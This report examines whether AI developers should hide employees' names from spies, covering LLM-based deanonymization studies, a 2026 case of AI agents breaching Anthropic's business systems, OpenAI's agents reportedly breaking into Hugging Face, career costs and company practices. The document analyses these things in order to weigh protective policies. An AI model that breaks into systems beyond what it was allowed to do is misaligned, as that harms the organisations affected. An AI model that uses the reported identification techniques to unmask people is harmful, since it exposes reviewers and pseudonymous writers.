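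If detection improves, a lack of reported cases should become stronger evidence that few are occurring. Ma reported that Anthropic has increased its counterintelligence hiring, which should help with detection. US rules also require listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, though companies need not explain how the intruder chose a victim. A rise in reported approaches would not necessarily mean that attacks had increased, since more people would be looking for them.

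A developer could test more directly whether attackers use public traces by printing a different contact address in each paper and on each staff web page. If a suspicious message reached an address that appeared in only one place, the sender, or whoever supplied the address, must have got it there. The developer could then count the suspicious messages that came from each source instead of guessing where attackers find AI researchers. The count would miss spies who make contact through LinkedIn or in person, and it would measure attempts rather than thefts.

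## Can names be hidden, and does hiding them work?

A developer that stops naming its staff removes names only from its future publications. Names in earlier reports survive in archives, on readers' computers and in other papers' bibliographies. If DeepSeek adopted a team byline tomorrow, anyone with a copy of its September 2026 report would still have about 465 names. Hiding names therefore mainly helps people who don't already have a public record.

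### How hidden names come back

Someone who published for six years before joining a developer has already made their speciality, university and closest collaborators public. If the new employer never names them, outsiders lack only the fact that they work there, and other people often reveal it. Suppose 100 teammates, friends and former classmates know about the new job, and each independently has a 2% chance of mentioning it publicly in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A company rule against such posts would lower the risk, but friends outside the company don't have to follow it.

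Names can also leak from a company's own records. In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through software from other companies, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026). Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report that drew on Washington Post coverage.

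The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral, founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, wrote in a draft report that weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

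Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some rules of the bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders to report flaws) and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. 凤凰网科技 reports that Stamos thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though everyone has difficulty with connected outside software.

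Pay records would identify many employees whom a search of papers would miss, including system administrators, security staff and new hires who have never published anything. Salaries would also give a rough ranking of seniority, but they wouldn't show who can read the model weights. Internal messages might be more useful for that, since people discuss the systems they work on. Neither company said how many employees' records the agents opened, so the incident shows that names can be obtained this way, but not that anyone has a full list.

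Anthropic said that Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. If so, the names of Anthropic's staff were only as safe as the sales and personnel software that held them. Conference organisers had the same problem when OpenReview leaked their reviewers' names.

### What silence gives away

When known researchers stop publishing, their absence can be informative. In the best-known case, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, looked through foreign physics journals in early 1942 while serving as an air force lieutenant. Papers on nuclear fission had almost disappeared, and the leading American physicists who used to write them were not publishing on other subjects either. Flyorov concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he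 wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

Flyorov was right that a programme existed. He could also guess roughly who might be in it, because he knew whose papers to expect in the journals. He could not learn from the journals who was doing what, where the work was or how far it had got. The Soviet Union relied on spies for that, and some of them had already sent reports from Britain. Stalin authorised a project later in 1942, but those reports make it hard to tell how much Flyorov's letter contributed.

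The inference depended on many regular authors stopping at the same time. A researcher who publishes an average of two papers a year, at random times, has an e^−2, or 14%, chance of publishing none in a given year, so one researcher's silence is weak evidence of anything. The chance that ten such researchers in one speciality would all publish nothing in the same year is e^−20, or about two in a billion, assuming they work independently. If that happens, something has happened to the group, though it may be something ordinary, such as a shared employer that no longer publishes.

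Omitting names reveals less if an AI developer does it for everyone. If it removes only one team's names, readers can compare the new report with the previous one and see which are missing. If it removes all of them, readers learn about the company's policy but not about any particular team. The developer would also have to avoid exceptions, such as letting most staff publish side projects under their own names while forbidding a few. Not publishing doesn't make recent graduates stand out in this way, because nobody was expecting a paper from them.

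### Identifying a writer from the text

Taking the name off a text used to protect most writers reasonably well, but it now offers little protection to people who have a lot of writing online. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples to compare, so they had to rely on their training.

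The largest test used 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the researchers, who had been a programme co-chair of the conference, ran this part of the study alone so that no colleague saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.5% of the time when the scoring allowed for abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and 50.2% of the time under a strict match. 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, gave the first figure as 55.4%.

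The second private set had 398 reviews from 26 conferences and workshops, but only six people wrote them. Desai and colleagues also tested newly published texts, including research papers and Reddit comments. The model's answer counted as correct if it named any co-author of a paper or gave the username of a Reddit commenter.

| Model | ICML 2020 reviews | 398 private reviews | Research papers | Reddit comments |
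|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 56.0% | 46.2% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% | 41.2% | 34.7% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 40.7% | 31.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 9.3% | 22.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 5.3% |

How often a model identifies a reviewer depends greatly on who the reviewer is. The researchers gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. In the smaller private set, Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior reviewers in 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four contributors in 23% of theirs. 一水's headline announces the end of the anonymous reviewer, which may be true for a well-known professor but not yet for a first-year doctoral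 student.

For the ICML reviewers, the best outside predictor of being identified was how often a person's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public collection of web text. Its correlation with the share of the person's reviews that Fable 5.2 identified was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers they had published and 0.11 for citations. Even 0.31 is modest, and the correlation for publications is weaker still, so an employee can't work out their own exposure by counting their papers.

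The models used what people wrote about as well as how they wrote. Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation referred to technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often when it could only describe the layout of a review. Among 1,559 signed reviews published by journals, it named the reviewer in 80% of the 106 that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the rest. Reviewers who leave out such citations remove an obvious clue, but they can still be identified.

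Someone who wants to unmask a writer could also use the model's stated confidence to pick out the answers that are likely to be right, and act only on those. On the newly published texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and had a confidence of 80% or more.

A list of candidates makes identification even easier. For 2,000 of the ICML reviews, the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The maximum possible was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Someone trying to identify which employee wrote an anonymous blog post about a developer could use the company's old author lists in the same way.

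Language models are much better than people at identifying who wrote an unsigned text. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models picked the right author from a group of experts in closely related fields 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers under the same conditions. A model may therefore recognise a writer's unsigned text even when the writer's closest colleagues wouldn't.

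Rewriting a text with AI can make its writer harder to identify, but not reliably. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the writer's style while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the 398 private reviews, but only from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments. Of 34 short stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, it identified 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterward. Model providers also prevent few of these identifications. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, yet each declined fewer than 2% of the texts through the API. Fable 5.2 declined far more often through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments.

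Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from the weights of a model already trained on them. Newer models can also recognize more people. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and identified nearly twice as many of the Reddit comments.

### Documents with many authors

A peer review has one author, but a developer's technical report may have hundreds, and editors have usually made their writing styles more alike. The results for reviews therefore may not apply to reports with a team byline.

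The nearest evidence comes from the study's 120 research papers, posted online between 19 and 22 October 2026. The researchers removed the names, affiliations, acknowledgements and reference lists but kept the citations within the text. Fable 5.2 identified at least one author for 46% of the papers. It succeeded for 85% of the 34 papers that AI-detection software classed as human writing, 41% of the 56 classed as mixed and 13% of the 30 classed as AI writing.

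Running a report through a language model may not hide its authors. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite the papers, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 35% to 31%. The papers that were already AI-written probably differed in other ways too. Their authors may have been less well known, or the AI may have supplied some of the ideas as well as the wording. Editing that leaves the technical content alone seems to protect a paper's authors less than it protects reviewers.

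A paper's subject does much to identify its authors. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each of the 34 human-written papers and asked it to name two people who worked on the problem, one senior and one early in their career. At least one of the two was an author in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% when the model was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked who wrote it. So a reader who knows the field could often find an author of an unsigned paper from its abstract, without analysing the style.

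This measure overstates the threat to a large team because naming one author counts as a success, however many the paper has. For a report by 400 people, a model could score as correct by naming the company's well-known chief scientist while the other 399 stay hidden. The people a model identifies also tend to be senior. With the full text, Opus 5.5's guess at a senior author was right for 65% of the papers, and its guess at a junior author added only 11 percentage points.

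An attacker might instead try to work out who wrote each section of a report, but shorter passages are harder to attribute. In the study's collection of fiction, Fable 5.2 identified 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Several people may also have rewritten a given section. Desai and colleagues did not test company reports, and their results give little reason to think that a model could recover a full contribution statement from one. An employer is easier to infer than a role, but a report with a team byline already shows the employer's name.

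The single-author results apply more directly to what employees write alone, such as peer reviews, anonymous blog posts and leaked memos. Removing names from a developer's reports does not make these texts harder to trace to the employees who wrote them, and it may give staff a false sense of security about them.

### Pseudonymous accounts

When a model attributes a Reddit comment to a username, it hasn't identified anyone, since Reddit already displays the username. Connecting the account with a real person is harder. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using AI agents that could search the web.

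The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. The agents then tried to identify each user. They got 226 of the 338 right (67%), got 25 wrong and mostly gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names they gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

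Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the people in their study were easier to find than most pseudonymous users. These people had linked their forum accounts to professional profiles, so they were not trying to stay hidden and may have written more freely about their jobs. A careful employee would avoid mentioning a university, a previous employer and a current project from the same account.

The researchers also tested the agents on interviews with people who had expected some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of conversations with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agents tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research. They identified nine, named the wrong person in two cases, and gave no answer in 22. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so even the nine are not certain. Another researcher had earlier identified six of 24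 by matching descriptions of projects to published papers. An AI researcher who describes an old project on an anonymous account faces the same risk, because the paper about that project lists its authors.

To see which steps mattered, the researchers built a second system that linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles in stages. It extracted facts from the posts, searched for similar profiles, compared the best candidates and rejected doubtful matches. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it identified 45% of the users. Without the stage in which a language model compared the candidates, it identified 4%, and an older statistical method identified 0.1%. Analysts have long linked records using names and universities, but this system works from ordinary conversation.

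### What hiding can still achieve

Developers can reduce the risk a good deal by removing roles and leaving the names. If the fictional developer with 2,000 staff replaced its infrastructure credit with one alphabetical list of authors, the chance that ten approaches would compromise an access holder would fall from 22% to 5%. Removing the names as well would lower it to 1.5%, so removing the roles accounts for more than four-fifths of the total reduction. The benefit would be smaller if the infrastructure staff described their jobs on their own profiles, because an attacker could use the profiles to identify them.

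Removing names from reports makes a complete list of researchers more expensive to compile. An attacker can copy 300 names from a report in a minute. Without those names, the attacker has to collect people from old papers, profiles and colleagues' posts, then check that each person still works at the organization. If each check cost as much as the agents in the study by Lermen and colleagues did per person, checking 1,000 candidates would cost between $1,000 and $4,000. This would use up the whole budget of the weakest attacker in RAND's classification, but an intelligence service with $10 million could easily afford it. The service still wouldn't know whom it had missed, and the people most likely to be missing are those with the fewest public traces.

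Old lists also go out of date. Suppose a developer names all 300 of its research staff in one report, then stops publishing names. Suppose also that 15% of the people on the list leave each year, while the total research staff grows by 25%.

| Years since the last named report | People on the list who still work there | Current research staff | Share of current staff on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
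| 0 | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| 1 | 255 | 375 | 68% |
| 2 | 217 | 469 | 46% |
| 3 | 184 | 586 | 31% |

After three years, 61% of the names on the list are still correct, but the list covers less than a third of the staff. This is more because the company has grown than because people have left. With no growth, the list would still cover 61% of the staff, so a developer that stopped growing would benefit much less from hiding names.

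The list also stays useful longer for some purposes than for others. The 116 people who have left may still remember research secrets. The 184 who stayed likely include many of the most senior staff, whom a recruiter or spy would probably want first.

Hiding names makes the biggest difference at the start of a career. Suppose two people join a developer on the same day. One has published for ten years, speaks at conferences and has thousands of posts online. The other has just finished a degree and has one student paper. If the developer names neither, it hides only the first employee's current project, because an outsider can still find out their speciality, collaborators and writing style, and probably their new employer.

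For the graduate, the same policy can hide nearly everything a targeter would want: the employer, role, project and colleagues. A model that has never seen the graduate's writing has almost no chance of recognising who wrote an unsigned text. On Reddit, for example, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 2% of comments by people who had not posted in that forum during the previous year, compared with 69% for those with more than 500 posts.

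DeepSeek gave up this protection when it named supporting staff in an early paper. Most of them later became authors, so leaving their names out would have hidden them only until then. If DeepSeek had always used a team byline, they might have stayed hidden even after that.

The graduate loses this protection, however, as soon as a public profile mentions the job, a friend posts congratulations or the graduate gives a conference talk. The developer can't restore it afterwards, so a policy of hiding names has to apply from the day someone accepts the offer. Even then, the graduate's salary and job offer will be in the company's personnel software.

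## What do science, careers and public scrutiny lose when staff are unnamed?

When an AI developer hides its employees' names, a new graduate with almost no public record gains the most privacy but may also lose the most, because researchers usually become known by putting their names on papers. Other scientists, future employers and the public also rely on those names.

### What a byline does

A byline gives authors credit, makes them answerable for errors, lets readers check their financial interests and shows whom to ask about a result. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires every author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or critically review the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for all of it. Authors should also know which co-author is responsible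 for each part.

ICMJE rules for medical journals let a large team publish under a group name, but the team must still identify the members who count as authors, and each of them must complete a disclosure form. AI developers publish their technical reports themselves and don't have to follow these rules.

A developer could replace some functions of a byline without naming everyone. Readers with questions need only one working address, and DeepSeek's shared mailbox may serve them as well as 465 names would. A company can accept responsibility for an error and correct it in its own name, although outsiders then can't judge whether the people who ran the experiment have a record of careful work. Authors can disclose their investments to an editor in confidence. Credit is much harder to replace because it helps researchers only if other people know which work is theirs.

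### Rules on anonymous and pseudonymous papers

AI researchers often post new papers on arXiv, a free online repository. Its *Policies for Format Requirements* require an author list and prohibit anonymous submissions, but don't mention pseudonyms or team bylines. Submitters must also have every co-author's consent, according to arXiv's page on *Authority Records*, so employees should at least know when their names are about to appear there.

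In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, warned that authors could face a one-year ban for submitting unchecked AI output. He reminded them that each author who signs a paper "takes full responsibility for all its contents", Research Information reported. That standard is demanding when the list of names is very long. If everyone in the appendix to DeepSeek's September report counted as an author, for example, the company's business and compliance staff would be responsible for the mathematics.

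The main machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but only during review. NeurIPS (2026) requires every author to keep a public career history that includes part-time consulting, and may reject a paper without review if an author's profile is out of date. An accepted paper must list outside funding for the work and the authors' relevant financial ties over the previous 36 months, however small the payments. A researcher whose employer insists on secrecy therefore can't publish at NeurIPS without naming that employer.

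ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* restricts authorship to "exactly those individuals who made a significant contribution" and prohibits fake identities and misleading biographical details. Authors disclose financial conflicts to the organisers when they submit a paper and summarise the relevant ones in the final version.

NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper with its authors' names only if they ask. ICLR has always named every submitted paper's authors once the review ends, and will do so again for its 2027 conference. Its organisers argue that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their names to it, whatever the outcome. A company that wants to keep a team secret therefore takes a bigger risk by submitting to ICLR, because a rejection would expose the team without giving it a publication.

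Journals occasionally allow pseudonyms. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, considered a paper by authors who had entered a competition outside their working hours. Two of them had used pseudonyms, one with the surname "999", and wanted to keep them. All the COPE members who gave advice opposed this, because readers should know who is responsible for a paper and what conflicts of interest they may have. The authors could instead state that they had worked independently of their employer. They should settle with the employer any concern that naming themselves might breach a work agreement.

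The COPE members would accept a pseudonym if publication could lead to an author's arrest or to violence, as long as the editor knew the real name. After taking legal advice, the journal reached a similar position. It would not accept a pseudonym solely because of privacy concerns or a dispute with an employer.

A pseudonym may also be temporary. In another case, two authors published under false names because their subject was controversial and they wanted a fair review. The journal found out two years later, and COPE told the journal it could consider printing a correction with their real names. In both cases the advice came from a small number of COPE members and is not formal guidance.

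AfricArXiv, a repository for African research, has a similar exception for scholars in danger. Under its *Policy on Pseudonymous Submissions for Scholars at Risk*, moderators verify an author's legal identity and consider each request separately. They refuse requests made for convenience and warn that they can't guarantee anonymity once a paper is online.

These exceptions exist to protect authors from physical harm or arrest, not to protect an employer's secrets. An AI researcher who has received death threats might therefore qualify, but one who worries about messages from fake recruiters probably wouldn't.

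### Apple's experience of secrecy

In October 2015 Bloomberg reported that Apple had never published an AI research paper, while researchers at competitors such as Google published regularly. AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says* summarised the findings. Apple's representatives at a leading AI conference the previous year had not said who employed them unless asked. The company told its AI staff to lock their offices whenever they left, and did not tell them what similar teams inside Apple were working on.

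Apple also did not let new hires update their LinkedIn profiles or announce their jobs on Twitter, according to a University of Guelph professor quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy*. This would have removed two of the public traces that most easily link a researcher to a new employer.

Academics thought Apple's secrecy was driving away good candidates, according to *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015). Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal said the strongest researchers didn't want to enter a closed environment and wanted to know whom they would work with, how much freedom they would have and whether they could remain part of the scientific community. Trevor Darrell of the University of California, Berkeley, said top students cared most about being able to keep publishing and maintain a presence in the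 field.

Neither said how many candidates had turned Apple down. Academics also benefit when companies share their research, and another of the critics worked at both Google and Berkeley. Apple was still hiring dozens of people for AI work and buying AI start-ups. But Apple changed its policy about 14 months later, which suggests that its managers also thought the drawbacks of the secrecy had become too great.

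In December 2016 Apple announced that its scientists could publish AI research. Its first AI paper appeared that month, signed by an Apple researcher and several colleagues. Reisinger (2016), in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, wrote that Apple made the change because its ban on publishing had hurt recruitment and its reputation for advanced research. Apple did not explain how it would choose which findings to publish.

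Apple then opened an online machine learning journal in July 2017 but left its articles unsigned. According to Fortune (2017), the first was a rewritten version of a paper from the previous autumn, with the researchers' names removed. The names were still public on the original paper, so removing them gave the researchers no real privacy.

Later articles about Apple's voice assistant carried the byline "Siri Team". AppleInsider noted that Apple's researchers were publishing papers under their own names elsewhere at the same time. Apple's *Machine Learning Research* website still lists a 2018 article by the "Audio Software Engineering and Siri Speech Team".

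Apple published nothing, and its staff could not say where they worked. Critics objected to both restrictions, which have different effects.

| | Staff are named | Staff are unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes research | Others can use and criticise the work, and its authors build a reputation (Apple's signed papers) | Others can use and criticise the work, but its authors gain little reputation (Apple's journal in 2017) |
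| Company publishes no research | Others know where people work, but not what they have achieved | Others see neither the people nor their work (Apple in 2015) |

Apple never tried publishing only unsigned research, or naming its staff without publishing anything, so its history can't show exactly how much harm each restriction did. Critics' complaints are a better guide, and most were about the exchange of ideas. One professor described Apple's researchers as "completely out of the loop". Unsigned papers would have helped other researchers comment on Apple's methods much more than LinkedIn profiles without any papers.

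The ban on publishing thus probably caused most of the damage to Apple's research. The two restrictions are harder to separate for a student choosing an employer, since an unsigned paper does little to make its author known in the field. A developer that publishes detailed reports without names could avoid much of the scientific harm that Apple's critics described, but its researchers would still have trouble building a reputation.

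### Who bears the career costs

Suppose two researchers each work on four papers at a developer that doesn't name its staff. Before joining, one had published 60 papers under their own name and the other had published one. When they look for new jobs, the first can show 60 of 64 papers (94%), while the second can show one of five (20%).

Famous researchers can remain visible even when their employer's publications are unsigned. Apple hired a well-known Carnegie Mellon University professor in October 2016, before it announced that its scientists could publish. When Apple opened its unsigned journal in July 2017, the professor promoted it on Twitter. A recent graduate on the same team would have had a much smaller audience and fewer earlier papers to cite.

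An unnamed researcher can still find work at another AI company, because the new employer can interview the candidate, set a technical test and speak to former colleagues. But candidates with no public record have more reason to prove their ability by describing their past work, and 华尔街见闻 reported that technical details already leak through job interviews. A developer that hides its staff's names to protect research secrets could therefore encourage some of them to reveal those secrets when they leave.

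Leaving staff unnamed also makes it easier for job candidates to exaggerate their experience. When employers were paying extra for anyone who had worked on Baidu's chatbot, a published list of the team would at least have let them confirm that a candidate had worked on it. Without a list, honest candidates may have to compete with people who falsely claim the same experience.

Unnamed staff probably find it harder to move to a university than to another company. Universities often judge candidates by their published work. Guo, Song and Zhang (2025) note in *When a Paper Has 1000 Authors* that individual citation counts are widely used in hiring. Someone who spends five years on unsigned research may appear to have done no research in that time.

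A signed paper remains evidence of an employee's work whatever the company later thinks of them. If the paper doesn't name them, the former employer could still confirm the work in a private reference, but the employee's prospects would then depend on the company's goodwill, which may disappear after a dispute or a move to a competitor.

Leaving staff unnamed can benefit their employer. Recruiters have more trouble finding unnamed staff, who also find it harder to leave if they can't show what they have done. A developer may therefore want to hide names even if it isn't very worried about spies. The company would save money through lower staff turnover, while junior employees would be harmed most.

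Naming only senior researchers would give the most protection to junior researchers, who have the least public exposure, but it would also deny them credit, which they need more than senior researchers do.

### How much credit a long list gives

An author loses less by going unnamed on a paper that has hundreds of other authors. Guo and colleagues give the example of a report on Google's Gemini models, which had 1,361 authors and received about 4,600 citations in 19 months. A simple count credits every author with all of those citations, whether they led the project or helped for a few weeks.

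If the 1,361 authors shared the citations equally, each would receive about 3.4, compared with 3.5 for each author on a two-person paper with seven citations. Equal shares would be unfair because some people must have contributed far more than others, but the comparison shows how little the author list reveals about any one person's achievement.

Another common measure is the h-index, the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each. The Gemini report can raise an author's h-index by only one, however many citations it gets. But someone named on ten such reports, each cited at least ten times, would have an h-index of at least 10 even if they had led none of the work.

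Guo and colleagues propose the SBCI index, a measure that balances an author's contributions to large and small papers. They found that it distinguished researchers better than older measures did, but they tested it on synthetic publication records, so their results don't show that it would identify the strongest members of a real AI team.

A name on a long contributor list confirms that a person worked on a famous model, which may be enough to get an interview. But it is weak evidence of what the person can do, so most people on such a list would lose less if it were removed than if their names were removed from a paper with three authors.

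A contribution statement gives much better evidence of a person's work than a list of names alone. A hiring committee would learn more from seeing that a candidate was one of 11 people who worked on pre-training data than from seeing the same name among hundreds of others. But the same detail would also be more useful to a thief looking for secrets about the training data. Removing the roles would therefore take away much of the list's career value along with much of the risk.

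Small signed papers could give junior staff more credit than a place on a long author list. The developer might let them publish work on less sensitive subjects, such as new ways to test a model, while keeping its training methods secret. People assigned to the most sensitive work would then have the fewest papers, which might draw attention to them.

### Scrutiny of AI developers

When an AI developer's employee makes a public claim, a name helps people check whether that person could know the facts and might benefit from the claim. In 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, joined a court filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One told Fortune (2025) that a large part of their life savings was in OpenAI shares, so they could lose a lot of money if Musk won. This makes it harder to dismiss that person's involvement as an attempt to profit.

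Employees can also criticise a company anonymously. In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose information about risks after other processes have failed. About half the signatories withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), so readers had to trust that someone had verified their identities. The named signatories and three leading AI researchers who endorsed the letter put their reputations at stake.

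The anonymous signatories wanted to hide their identities from their employers as well as the public. A team byline hides names only from outsiders, because the company knows who wrote its report, so it doesn't protect an employee who disagrees with management.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much the public can learn from named employees. The company had just fired three people who worked on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two of the three had helped investigate. OpenAI had let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack.

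On 8 October the three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which rules applied. They urged OpenAI to bring in the outside auditors it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

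They also gave their own accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak, METR's technical contact during the investigation, said OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR but had put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company had complained of too much contact with outside safety groups and had implied that Balesni leaked intellectual property, which Balesni denied. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email. In the letter, the three wrote that Wang had received this access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported the mistake within minutes.

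OpenAI denied punishing the three researchers for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the company's statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not disclose the specific violations. OpenAI also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

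Because the three former employees used their names, readers could check what jobs they had held and compare their accounts with OpenAI's statements. Readers still couldn't tell who was right, because the three had an interest in defending their reputations and only OpenAI had the full records of its investigation. In an internal memo that formed part of the company's defence, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. NPR did not name the research leader, so readers couldn't tell whether that person had helped make the decision.

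The letter had warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR. But METR was among the outside assessors that OpenAI brought in the following month. It is unclear whether the letter influenced that decision, because OpenAI had promised more access before the dismissals.

Speaking publicly had personal drawbacks for the three, who wrote that they had not told the media about their dismissals and would have preferred to avoid the attention. News coverage now links their names to a famous investigation, a group of outside contacts and a grievance against their former employer. All of these details would help a spy looking for someone who knows a company's secrets and may be angry with it.

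A policy of unsigned papers would not have stopped Korbak, Wang and Balesni from publishing the letter, but it could make it harder for future critics to show that they know the subject. The three could point to a paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning that they had started before they joined OpenAI, and two of them were its lead authors. Someone who had spent a whole career on unsigned reports would have no such paper, and might need a journalist or former colleague to confirm even where they had worked.

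## What do AI developers do about staff names, and which policies hold up?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, is the clearest example of an AI developer that keeps its staff out of public view. In March 2025 it had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on LinkedIn, according to Israel Hayom (2025), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. SSI's website contained little more than a 223-word mission statement. Job candidates reportedly had to put their phones in a signal-blocking case before entering the office. CTech's *Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32B* described a Tel Aviv office with no sign and quiet hiring.

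Neither article gives SSI's reason for keeping staff off LinkedIn. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, and Sutskever had told associates that its approach differed from OpenAI's. A rival who knew what SSI's researchers specialised in might be able to guess the approach, and a recruiter who knew their names could try to hire them. The policy could therefore be meant to protect the product, prevent poaching or stop spies.

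The secrecy was incomplete, since CTech's article named a new recruit and the recruit's university. SSI's small size should make such a rule easier to keep, because 20 people have fewer friends and former classmates than 2,000 do. But each name is also more useful to an attacker. If five of the 20 could read the model weights, a random employee would have a 25% chance of having access, compared with 3% at the fictional developer with 2,000 staff.

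### Practice at the larger developers

OpenAI and Google still print long lists of contributors in some of their reports. Anthropic, Meta and xAI's rules for deciding whom to name are less clear. The best-known security measures at the larger companies control where employees can go, what they can access and what they may say.

OpenAI's offices use turnstiles and "tented spaces" to separate some areas from the rest, and private meeting rooms have different access rules from public ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff. Constantin describes the measures at OpenAI and Anthropic as defences against state espionage. Meta's closed building would also help keep unreleased products secret from the rest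 of the company.

Google has used an AI system since 2018 to look for suspicious behaviour in employees' activity and document-access records, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The article also reports that workers at leading AI laboratories have to use privacy screens on public transport and that their training warns them about company-branded clothing. Such clothing also publicly reveals where someone works, and leaving it at home does not hinder research.

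Google also restricts what some employees can say publicly. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are frustrated by these legally binding limits, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. The limits do not hide anyone's identity. A spy could still find an employee's name on a paper, while the public might not hear the employee's opinion of it.

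Developers are also hiring people to catch spies. Ma reports that OpenAI hired 22 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from nine in 2025, and that most such jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. At those salaries, Anthropic's 33 hires in 2026 would cost it between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year. The figures come from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, so outsiders can count even the counterintelligence staff.

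### Practice in government

Governments give their staff more explicit advice about what to reveal. The UK government's *National Security Vetting and Social Networking Sites* (2022) tells people with a security clearance never to advertise it online and to remove any mention immediately. It is less strict about job titles and workplaces, asking people to use their judgement about whom they tell. It strongly recommends refusing contact requests from strangers. Anyone who fails to use discretion may have their clearance reviewed, which could put their job at risk.

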